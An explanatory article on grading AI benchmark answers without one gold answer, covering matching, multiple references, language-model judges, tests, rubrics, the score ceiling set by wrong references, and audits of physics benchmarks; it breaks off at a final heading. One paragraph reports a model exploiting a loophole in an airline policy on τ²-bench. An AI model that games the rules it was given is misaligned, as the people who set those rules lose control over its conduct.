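# Grading AI Answers Without a Single Gold Answer: Multiple References, Judges, Tests and Rubrics

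## Five ways to grade the same answer

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. Each task, or item, consists of a question or problem and the material prepared for marking the response. A grader turns the response into a score. The grader can be a person, but a benchmark run may produce thousands of responses, so developers often use a program or a second language model instead. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls an evaluation "automated" only if no human directly judges whether individual items are correct. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

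The simplest automated grader compares a model's output with one stored answer per item, called the reference answer or gold answer. The benchmark's developers write down the response they regard as correct. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) defines a reference as text that "can be considered to be correct", for instance because a human wrote or checked it. The definition has to be this modest because gold answers are often wrong.

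Developers like reference answers because, once they are written, a computer can mark ten thousand responses for almost nothing and give the same response the same mark every time. Anyone who doubts a mark can compare the response with the reference. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, lists speed, low cost, reproducibility and easy debugging as strengths of code-based graders, which include string matching. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Anthropic's guide also lists brittleness as a weakness of code-based graders, because they reject valid responses that do not fit the expected pattern.

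### One task and one program

A small programming task, writing a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, shows how the alternatives work. The median is the middle number once the list is in order, or the mean of the two middle numbers if the length is even. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task as item 47 of HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems. Every problem comes with a description in English, a working solution and several tests. OpenAI's dataset card labels the solution "canonical".

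Even this item has a flaw in the copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The description includes two worked examples, and the second gives 15.0 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20. In order, those numbers are −10, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 1000, so the median is 8, halfway between 6 and 10. Fifteen is halfway between the next pair, 10 and 20. The stored solution and the tests both have the right value.

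Suppose a model responds with this, Program A:

```python
def median(l):
    s = sorted(l)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

The program sorts the list, picks two positions and averages the numbers there. Python counts positions from zero, and the double slash divides and rounds down. With six numbers, the positions are 2 and 3, the two in the middle. With five numbers, both positions are 2, so the program averages the middle number with itself. An empty list has no number at either position, so the program crashes.

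### Matching stored solutions

An exact match compares two texts character by character. The stored HumanEval solution treats odd and even lengths as separate cases and Program A does not, so Program A scores zero even though it is correct. Rejecting a correct answer this way is a strict error. Chen and colleagues consider the problem fundamental for code, because many other programs can do the same job as the stored one and a text comparison cannot account for them.

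A fuzzy match gives partial marks for resemblance. BLEU, a measure that comes from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Program A would now earn some marks, but far worse programs would earn more. Program B is the stored solution with both positions in the even-length case shifted one place along. It returns 15.0 for the six-number list and crashes on a list of two, yet its text is almost identical to the stored solution. A grader that accepts it makes a lenient error, which means accepting an incorrect answer. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) shows that two snippets that differ by a single colon can be nearly the same by BLEU's measure, although one of them will not run. The same paper found a strong correlation, on average, between resemblance scores and test results. But the scores of correct and incorrect programs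 overlapped considerably, so a resemblance score is weak evidence about any one program.

A language model can also do the comparing. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), such graders recognise correct answers written in an unusual form. They still compare every answer with one stored solution. Someone chose that solution, and someone, not always the same person, decided how closely an answer must match it.

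Multi-reference grading stores several solutions, compares the answer with each of them and normally keeps the best match:

score(answer) = max over i of similarity(answer, referenceᵢ)

Program A gets full marks if the file includes a solution that averages two positions. A program that repeatedly removes the largest and smallest numbers until one or two remain needs its own solution in the file, and so does a program that calls a library function. The grader keeps the best match, so adding a solution can raise a score but never lower it. Strict errors therefore become rarer as the file grows, but lenient errors may not, because one faulty solution makes the grader accept every answer with the same fault.

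Ito and colleagues explain that many language tasks need several references because people can express the same information in many ways, none of them necessarily better than the others. They also point out that humans must create and verify each reference. For a median function, this takes an afternoon. The people who compile the references decide which correct answers to include and when to stop adding more.

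### A judge with no solution

In reference-free judging, a language model acts as the judge and receives only the task and the program. It can score one program or pick the better of two (pairwise evaluation). *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) explains that this is attractive for code because developers need neither reference solutions nor tests.

A capable judge would probably accept Program A. It is harder to predict whether it would deduct anything for the crash on an empty list, because the task does not mention empty lists. A judge that trusts the 15.0 in the faulty example will reject Program A for returning 8.0. A judge that works out the median from the definition will accept the program and may flag the example as a mistake, but the method does not guarantee that a judge will do this.

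People now decide which judge to use and how to word its instructions, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* notes that verdicts are sensitive to both. Verdicts can also differ between runs when nothing else changes. Anthropic recommends giving the judge a way out, such as returning "Unknown", when it lacks the information to decide. This helps when the judge can tell it is unsure, but it helps less when the judge makes the same error as the program's author.

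### Running the program

Execution-based checking runs the program, regardless of how it is written. HumanEval's item has five tests, each of which passes a list to the function and compares the result with a stored value. Program A passes all five. None of the tests uses an empty list, which would crash both Program A and the benchmark's own stored solution.

The definition of a median doesn't cover empty lists, so a program can pass or fail a test solely because of the convention the test follows. An exercise from Invent with Python, a site with programming lessons, tests an empty list first and accepts only `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". Program A fails that exercise. Data 8's *HW06* (2015), a university homework sheet, tells students to assume that the list is not empty, and under that rule Program A is entirely correct. A median function in JavaScript on Deno returns `NaN`,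 "not a number", for an empty list.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) trace two kinds of misgrading to the task descriptions and tests that people write. If a description leaves input ranges and exceptions open, a capable model can fail by reading the task differently from the person who wrote the tests. Too few tests let wrong programs pass. This can also happen with the median item, because all five of its lists contain only whole numbers. Program C, a version of Program A that drops everything after the decimal point before sorting, passes every test but returns 0 as the median of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9.

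Liu and colleagues propose to remedy the vagueness with contracts, lines of code that state which inputs are legitimate. A line requiring at least one number would settle the dispute over the empty list, because a person would have made the decision and written it where the model can see it. The people who write tests therefore decide which inputs to try and what the right output is for each.

### Checking a rubric

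Tests apply only to output that runs, and they don't measure whether the code is readable, secure or easy to maintain. A rubric can cover these qualities. It is a list of criteria, usually weighted, written for one task, and each criterion is a single statement that an answer either meets or doesn't. The idea comes from educational measurement. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say a rubric should have explicit wording, an organised structure, and criteria that are independent of one another and that a grader can verify separately and reproducibly. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from atomic ones, where every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

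Usage varies. The government network's guidance describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with its own requirements. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for the yes-or-no form, which HealthBench (medical conversations) and PaperBench (replication of research papers) have adopted. For the median task, such a rubric might look like this:

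| Criterion | Points | Program A |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the middle number when the length is odd | 4 | met |
| Returns the mean of the two middle numbers when the length is even | 3 | met |
| Leaves the caller's original list unchanged | 1 | met |
| Handles an empty list without crashing | 2 | not met |

Program A's score is the points for the criteria it meets divided by the total points, giving 8 out of 10. HumanEval's stored solution would get the same score for the same reason. So the gold answer can lose points under a rubric, which can't happen when answers are graded by matching them to it. The score also depends directly on the rubric author's priorities. If the author cares a lot about empty lists and makes the last criterion worth 8 points instead of 2, the same program scores only 8 out of 16.

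The rubric's author chooses the criteria and how much each is worth. A person, a program or a judge must still decide whether the answer meets each criterion, though these narrower questions make a judge's work easier.

### Grading the graders

Meta-evaluation helps decide which grader to trust by comparing each grader's verdicts with those of human experts. The table below shows the verdicts on the three programs, with a pass mark of 8 points for the rubric. The last row gives the opinion of a programmer who assumes that lists are never empty.

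| Grader | A: averages two positions | B: positions shifted by one | C: drops decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one stored solution | reject | reject | reject |
| Exact match, several solutions including A | accept | reject | reject |
| Judge with no solution | depends on judge | depends on judge | depends on judge |
| HumanEval's five tests | accept | reject | accept |
| Rubric | accept | reject | depends on whether the checker tries decimals |
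| Human expert | accept | reject | reject |

The single stored solution and the five tests each agree with the expert on two of the three programs, but they err in opposite directions. Matching makes a strict error on Program A, and the tests make a lenient error on Program C. The agreement rate alone doesn't show this difference. The row for several solutions shows agreement on all three programs only because Program A happened to be one of the stored solutions.

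The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sound advice, but the expert's verdict is also a decision. If a different expert insisted that an empty list must return `None`, all three programs would be wrong. Exact match with one stored solution, which rejected all three, would then be right every time, while the tests would be right about only one program. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. The median task does not meet that standard until someone specifies what to do with an empty list.

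Two competent programmers can settle that in a minute. An answer that is better than anything its graders had in mind is harder to grade. Python stores decimal numbers only up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If the two middle numbers are both close to that limit, Program A and HumanEval's stored solution add them, exceed the limit and return infinity. Program D halves each number before adding, so it returns the right value. A model that wrote Program D for this reason would have avoided a fault in the reference, but its answer would pass the same five tests as Program A, get the same 8 points and fail the exact match. Only the judge model could give it extra credit, and only if it identified the problem.

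Something similar happened on a real benchmark, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the task as written, although by Anthropic's account its solution was better for the customer. The airline might have agreed with the failing grade. The example raises the question of which of the five methods can still show when a model knows more than the people who prepared the grading material.

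## How one stored answer limits a score

Matching against one stored answer cannot show it, and a short calculation gives the size of the loss. Suppose that a share r of a benchmark's reference answers are right and that, where the reference is right, the grader accepts a correct answer with probability s. A perfect solver answers every question correctly. On the share r of questions, it earns the mark with probability s. On the others, its correct answer contradicts the reference, so a grader that follows the reference rejects it. The solver can therefore expect

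score = r × s

The single-reference ceiling is the score a perfect solver would get when each answer is graded against one stored reference. If 90% of the references are right and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers when the reference is right, the ceiling is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, the perfect solver loses 100 marks because the reference is wrong and another 45 because the grader rejects a correct answer.

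Suppose a solver knows the subject as well as the benchmark's authors and repeats all their mistakes. Its answers agree with all 1,000 references, so it loses only the 5% that the grader fails to recognise and scores 95%. That is 9.5 points more than the perfect solver, even though this solver answers only 900 questions correctly. A model's score would therefore fall by 9.5 points if it improved from the authors' level to perfection.

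Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general formula that also covers solvers that are sometimes wrong. Write θ for the solver's true accuracy, q₁ for the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer, and q₀ for the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Then

expected score = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

For a perfect solver θ is 1, so the score is q₁. This q₁ is the product r × s, in which one factor depends on the references and the other on the grader. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. With that judge, a model that is right half the time scores 60% and a perfect one scores 90%, so a real difference of 50 points shrinks to 30. The score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it.

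The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the true accuracy, if people mark a sample of the answers to provide estimates of q₁ and q₀. This corrects the average but does not reveal which references are wrong. It also requires people who know the right answers, and Lee and colleagues assume that such people are available.

### Scoring above the ceiling

Some models score above the ceiling set by label errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of a benchmark in which models sort scanned documents into 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume. They judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, so a perfect classifier should score about 89.5%. The best reported score is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, the model with that score must have repeated the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the test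 pages.

The model could have learned the mistakes in training, because developers train on 320,000 pages from the same collection and about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among them. The 10.5% figure also depends on judgement, because the original release did not define its categories and Larson and Leach had to write the definitions.

A model that has not learned a benchmark's labels is less likely to repeat the errors in them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested this on the task of choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence. After human reviewers changed 211 of the benchmark's labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks on those items and lost 5, whereas a model that had memorised the old labels would have lost marks. Wrong references therefore lower the score of a model like GPT-5.5.

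The ceiling matters little when a model scores far below it. *TamilEOT* (2026) is a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Its estimated ceiling is 97.1%, based on 197 clips and one listener. The best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points lower, so wrong labels could account for only about a fifth of its errors.

### Three ways to lose a mark

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports a Yale-led audit of six physics benchmarks. Its examples illustrate three separate reasons why a strong model's correct answer to a difficult question can score zero.

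The simplest problem is a wrong reference. One question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. Neither part of the fraction can be negative, but the stored answer is −√2. The algebra in the reference solution is right, but the last line has an arithmetic error and should give 2 − √2. A correct reference can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared stored answers with current information from the web and found cases where models' answers matched the web but not the benchmark. Developers also copy errors when they build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into later benchmarks whose developers had assumed the old answers were correct.

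An underspecified question has no single right answer. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, includes a question about a magnetic material that asks for an energy to three decimal places. The question doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use for the spin of the particles, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. In the formula, such a question counts as a fraction of a right reference. If physicists would choose each convention half the time, a perfect solver would match the stored answer half the time.

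Finally, the grader may mark an equivalent answer wrong. One problem in PHYBench, whose problems go up to Physics Olympiad level, is to find the tension in a rope around three identical balls on a smooth surface, with a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6), and the reference is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6P/(3 × 6), which equals the reference. PHYBench's grader uses a measure called Expression Edit Distance, which compares formulas as written, and it gave the answer zero.

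The choice of checking software can change s a great deal. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four automatic checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of 4,990 reference answers in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With r at 0.90, the ceiling would then be between 48% and 86%. Real answers usually stay closer to the expected form than these rewrites did, so the range in practice is probably narrower. One checker was also too lenient. It allowed a difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

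The value of s can fall as models improve, which lowers the ceiling on the score. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that widely used rule-based maths checkers accept 86% of correct answers on average, and that the share falls as the model answering gets stronger. They explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems, where the checkers misjudge correct answers.

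Difficult benchmarks also tend to have a lower r because of how developers choose the questions. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of them with wrong references, and keeps only those that a current model fails. If the model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of them remain. All 50 faulty questions also remain, because the model's correct answers do not match the references. The share of wrong references rises from 5% to 21%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that this kind of selection concentrates label errors in image benchmarks. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated that benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's.

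### Six physics benchmarks under audit

Ansari and colleagues wanted to know why physicists found the models so capable when the models scored so badly on physics benchmarks. They used only text questions with a definite final answer, taken from six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw mostly on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote the questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (the theory of solids and other condensed matter) and HLE-Physics. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects.

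On four of the benchmarks, the team first ran GPT-5.6-Sol and collected the questions on which the grader rejected every attempt. The model had up to five attempts on PHYBench and HLE-Physics but only one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Of 502 questions, 250 went to physics PhD students for review. The students looked at the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system. They then assigned one of three labels:

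- benchmark error, if the question or the reference was defective;
- grader error, if both were sound and the model's answer was correct;
- model error, if the model was wrong.

Of the 250 rejections, 143 were attributed to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12, fewer than one in twenty, to the model.

On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question they could cover, including those the model had passed, and repaired defective ones where possible. On the other four benchmarks, the team removed defective questions. It then reran the models, with a language model as the judge, and averaged the scores over four attempts.

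| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions, before → after | GPT-5.6-Sol, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
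| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

The PRISM-Physics row gives real values for the formula. The reviewers found 26 of the 100 questions defective, so r is at most 0.74. In the audit run, the grader accepted 26 answers and rejected 48 correct ones. If the accepted answers were all correct, s was 26 out of 74, or 0.35, and the ceiling was 26%. One of the rejected answers was a four-part answer about a diver slowing down in water. It differed from the reference only in notation, such as writing the depth as x(t) instead of x. A reviewer noted that the two were identical.

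On PHYBench, the grader's strictness also changed the ranking. Before the audit, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After it, all three scored between 87.6% and 90.2%, with GPT-5.6-Sol narrowly first. Most of the original 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol therefore didn't reflect a difference in physics ability. s can differ between models, and when it does, a leaderboard partly measures which models write formulas in the form the grader accepts.

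GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the team removed 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed on every attempt in the audit run. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, since the model earned about 96 marks on the original set and about 91 on the remaining 116 questions. If the reviewers were right about the 86 removed questions, the highest achievable score on the original set was about 57%, and the model's 47.3% was close to it. If they were wrong about many of them, the corrected score is too high. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model's answer to a removed question was often correct, so they had not simply discarded its failures.

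CMT-Benchmark provides a cleaner comparison. Specialists repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and the same judge marked the answers before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's marks rose from about 30 out of 50 to about 43 out of 49. However, a repaired question is not quite the same as the original. In one case, the reference listed statements a and c as true, and the model chose a and b. The specialist added several missing assumptions to the question and changed the reference to a, b and c. Given the new wording, the model also chose all three. The original reference was incomplete, but the model's original answer did not match the new reference either.

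Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the auditors solved 56 of its 70 challenges themselves and marked the model against their own solutions. It scored 82.59% on the original questions, before any were repaired. The 14 challenges they left out cannot explain the difference, because the model would still have scored 66% overall if it had failed all of them.

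Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from how the answers were marked, not from flaws in the questions. They could not tell whether the official references are wrong or the official grader is too strict, because they could see neither the references nor the individual verdicts. Their own marking may also have been more generous than the official grader's. Anthropic's separate attempt to correct CritPt gives some support. After experts amended 31 problem statements, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%, though with a different judge and a different set of questions.

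Newer models still score low on the uncorrected CritPt. GPT-6 Astra gets no more than 32%, according to *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), a post by one of the audit's co-authors. Yet the same model scored 98% on 50 unpublished research-level problems used to test AI agents in *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026). Raju's problems may be easier, since a world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but the difference is so large that it is hard to accept the CritPt score as a measure of physics ability.

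### What the auditors did not look for

The corrected scores come from smaller sets of questions than the originals, except on CMT-Benchmark, where the difference is one question. On four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at rejected answers, and no one checked the answers that graders had accepted on another 252 questions. The audit could therefore find grading that was too strict but not grading that was too lenient. An answer that was wrong in the same way as its reference would have been accepted and left unchecked. The corrected scores would be too high by the number of such answers, plus any others that the new judge wrongly accepted.

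Searches that start from disagreement between models and references also miss mistakes that the two share. There is still good evidence that such disagreements are worth checking. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They ran 12 models on 5,406 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Of the 69 questions in dispute, 63 had a wrong stored answer.

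The physics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Two reviewers labelled each of 196 questions, and a third settled the 56 on which they differed. In 34 of these disputes, they disagreed about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, which makes no difference to whether the model was right. In the other 22, about 11% of the questions with two reviewers, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. That is not enough to overturn a result of 238 out of 250, but it does mean the experts were not unanimous. The AI-written preliminary reviews may also have pulled the reviewers towards agreement with the model, and the study did not measure this.

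### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

An earlier project, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, February 2026), covered every subject in Humanity's Last Exam and sorted all 2,500 items in two stages. Its experts could leave a question undecided.

In the first stage, outside experts judged the problem, the final answer and the written reasoning separately. Several language models then attempted each problem eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the reference. Internal experts kept an item unchanged only if they had positive reasons to think that both the problem and the answer were sound. This produced 668 valid items.

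The second stage dealt with faulty items that looked repairable. Two teams worked independently on each one, correcting the problem first, then the solution and then the answer, without changing what the item was meant to test. Models generated additional repairs, and a final group of experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired items. The remaining 689 are uncertain, and the dataset records why and what kind of specialist might resolve the doubt.

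Only 27% of the items passed unchanged, but r is well above 0.27 because some repairs changed only the written reasoning, which is not scored. The models' results give a rough estimate of r. On questions whose problem or answer changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. Over the full text-only set, it gained about 10 points. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the questions had a changed problem or answer. The figures for most of the other models give a similar share. That would put r near 0.74 at most, and lower if any of the uncertain items contain errors.

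Across the models tested, the gains were about 7 to 10 points on the full set and 30 to 40 on the repaired questions. The repairs also changed how overconfident the models appeared, because a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the reference is wrong. Zhai and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with how often it was right. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's error on this measure fell from 63 to 28.

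Reviewers for *HLE-Verified* found valid problem statements in 30% of the physics items that did not pass its first stage, and left most of the rest as uncertain. The Yale-led reviewers, who had no "uncertain" option, called 86 of their 98 HLE-Physics cases benchmark errors. The difference may partly reflect that missing option and partly greater expertise in physics among the Yale-led reviewers.

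Expertise matters for finding the faults. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu and Deng, 2026) corrected a benchmark of scientific programming, and scores on its subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. The paper reports that 78% of the defects that had held scores down required specialist physics or mathematics to detect. As models improve, fewer people are qualified to repair the references, and adding more references per question requires the same people.

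### Judges that overrule the reference

The formula assumes that the grader follows the reference. String matching always does, but a language model can also draw on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether judges follow the reference as instructed when it is false.

Researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong one. For a question about how many schools the University of California has, they changed the reference from 10 to 126. In one version of the study, the swapped reference was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. In another, GPT-5 wrote a plausible wrong answer. The researchers also prepared two responses, a sentence giving the true answer and a sentence giving the swapped one. Each of 13 judges marked both responses against both references. The researchers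 told the judges to grade against the reference provided, so with 126 as the reference, a judge should accept the sentence with 126 and reject the one with 10.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The next table separates the different kinds of behaviour behind these averages. Its last two columns apply the measured rates to the earlier example, where 90% of references are right and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers to the questions with right references.

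| Judge, with a false reference | Accepts an answer that repeats the reference | Accepts the true answer | Perfect solver would score | Solver that repeats the authors' mistakes would score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 86.3% | 95.4% |

GPT-4o usually rejected both answers. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, often accepted the true answer even though it was instructed to reject it. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, which makes it the best judge by the study's standard but restores almost the whole penalty for being right when the reference is wrong. The calculation is only an illustration, because real mistakes in references are rarely as absurd as 126 campuses, and judges followed a false reference more often when it was plausible. With plausible swaps on SciQ,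 GPT-4o fell to 77.1% and GPT-5 to 98.1%.

A judge that ignores the reference can hide a bad one. If it accepts a correct answer that conflicts with the reference, the score looks normal and nobody has a reason to check the stored answer. An audit of rejected answers, like the one on the four physics benchmarks, would miss that question. The judge is in effect grading without a reference, but the published method still describes a comparison with one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) contains a case in which no reference had been swapped. Someone had asked about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*, and the reference named an actress from the 2003 film. The model replied that the two children in the story have no names. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, marked this correct despite the reference. The mark was arguably fair, but it concealed the fact that the question had more than one reasonable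 reading. The researchers noticed only because they were checking 30 verdicts by hand.

The same habit can cause errors when the stored answer is right, because a judge that firmly believes something else may reject a model's answer that agrees with the reference. That lowers s on questions where the reference is more reliable than the judge. The evidence for this is less direct, because most of the experiment used false references. In one version, Lee, Hwang and colleagues selected questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and swapped in the judge's answer. A judge that always followed its own beliefs should have been much more accurate with the swapped reference, but accuracy was nearly the same with both. Judges seem to overrule a reference mainly when they are confident, which fits the study's finding that they departed from the reference more on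 long-settled facts than on fast-changing ones.

Instructions help only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step before deciding increased the loss to 66.2. The researchers read 50 explanations in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. In all of them, the judge had used its own knowledge to override the reference. In one, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was the actor Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, then failed the response that matched the reference.

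## Several reference answers instead of one

A judge is sometimes right to overrule a bad reference, but developers can't predict when it will do so. Multi-reference grading gives them more control. It normally uses a maximum rule, which scores an answer by its similarity to the closest stored reference.

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for several references with a call to an emergency line. The caller wants to report a break-in, and the stored reply is to ask when it happened. The operator could just as well ask whether anything was stolen, whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or promise to send someone. If similarity is 1 when two replies mean the same thing and 0 otherwise, a model that asks whether anyone is hurt scores 0 against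 the original reference, but 1 when all five replies are stored and the best match counts. Averaging over the five would give it only 0.2, because its reply matches only one of them.

The practice comes from machine translation, where Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU in 2002 to work with several references. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words in a translation that occur in any of the references, so a translation can earn credit for a beginning that matches one reference and an ending that matches another. The maximum rule instead compares the translation with each reference separately. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, tried BLEU both ways and found that the scores agreed with human ratings almost equally well. Researchers have also used several references for dialogue and for question generation, in which a model writes questions about a passage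 and the same question can be worded in many ways.

### What each extra reference adds

Suppose the correct answers to a set of questions fall into four kinds. One perfect solver gives the first kind 70% of the time, the second 15%, the third 10% and the fourth 5%. Another perfect solver gives them 40%, 15%, 15% and 30% of the time. Assume one stored reference lets the grader recognise every answer of the same kind, and the developers add a reference for each kind in order.

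| References stored | First solver's score | Second solver's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 85% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

For the first solver, each new reference takes as much work as the last but adds fewer points: 15, then 10, then 5. Developers could reasonably stop at three, but the second solver would then lose 30 points in every 100 without making a mistake. That solver might use the fourth kind of answer because it is the better method, and the developers might have left it out because they didn't know it. Adding more references of the other three kinds wouldn't earn those correct answers any points.

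The extra references here raise s in the formula for the single-reference ceiling, r × s, where s is the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer when the reference is right.

### Conversations with five references

Gupta and colleagues tested the rule on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They took 1,000 conversations, cut each one off at every possible point and paid online workers to write four more replies to each of the 6,740 resulting openings. They then used six measures of similarity to score replies from four dialogue programs and from people.

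With one reference, people ranked fourth out of five on all six measures. On five of the six, they beat only a program that picked ready-made replies from its training data. With several references, people ranked first on four measures and second on the other two, slightly behind a simple neural network. The programs were weak by today's standards, so a grader that ranked three of them above people was not measuring the quality of the conversation.

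The new scores also agreed better with human ratings, although the agreement was still weak. On 500 rated replies, the rank correlation between the ratings and a version of BLEU rose from 0.03 to 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding references helped up to about eight, but most of the gain came from the first three to five.

The comparison may favor the human replies somewhat. One worker wrote all four new replies to an opening, and the human reply under test came from the same set, so the worker's habits of wording could have raised its score. The new replies were also slightly lower in quality than the originals. When other workers rated a sample, they judged 8% of the new replies neutral or inappropriate, compared with 5% of the originals. Gupta and colleagues note that dull replies also score higher when there are more references. "I don't know" is more likely to resemble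 one of five references than a single reference.

### Ten rewordings of one reference

Tang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword every reference in ten ways, using a different instruction for each, such as changing the sentence structure or using less formal language. They tested these rewordings on systems from a 2022 translation contest, checking how often a measure put two systems in the same order as human raters did. Extra rewordings help more when a measure handles paraphrases poorly. Agreement with the raters rose from 71.5% to 77.7% for BLEU, but only from 82.8% to 83.9% for COMET, a trained measure that already copes with paraphrases.

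Taking the maximum also mattered. When Tang and colleagues averaged scores over the references instead, the results agreed less with human judgments of individual Chinese–English translations than single-reference scores did, across the measures they tried.

Another GPT-3.5 model judged that 94.6% of the rewordings kept the original meaning. If the faults are independent, a set of ten contains at least one bad rewording about 43% of the time. Yet removing the suspect ones hardly changed the results, probably because few translations resembled a bad rewording more closely than a good one. A more serious problem is that all ten rewordings depend on the original, so they will repeat a mistake such as naming the wrong city.

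### References that share their mistakes

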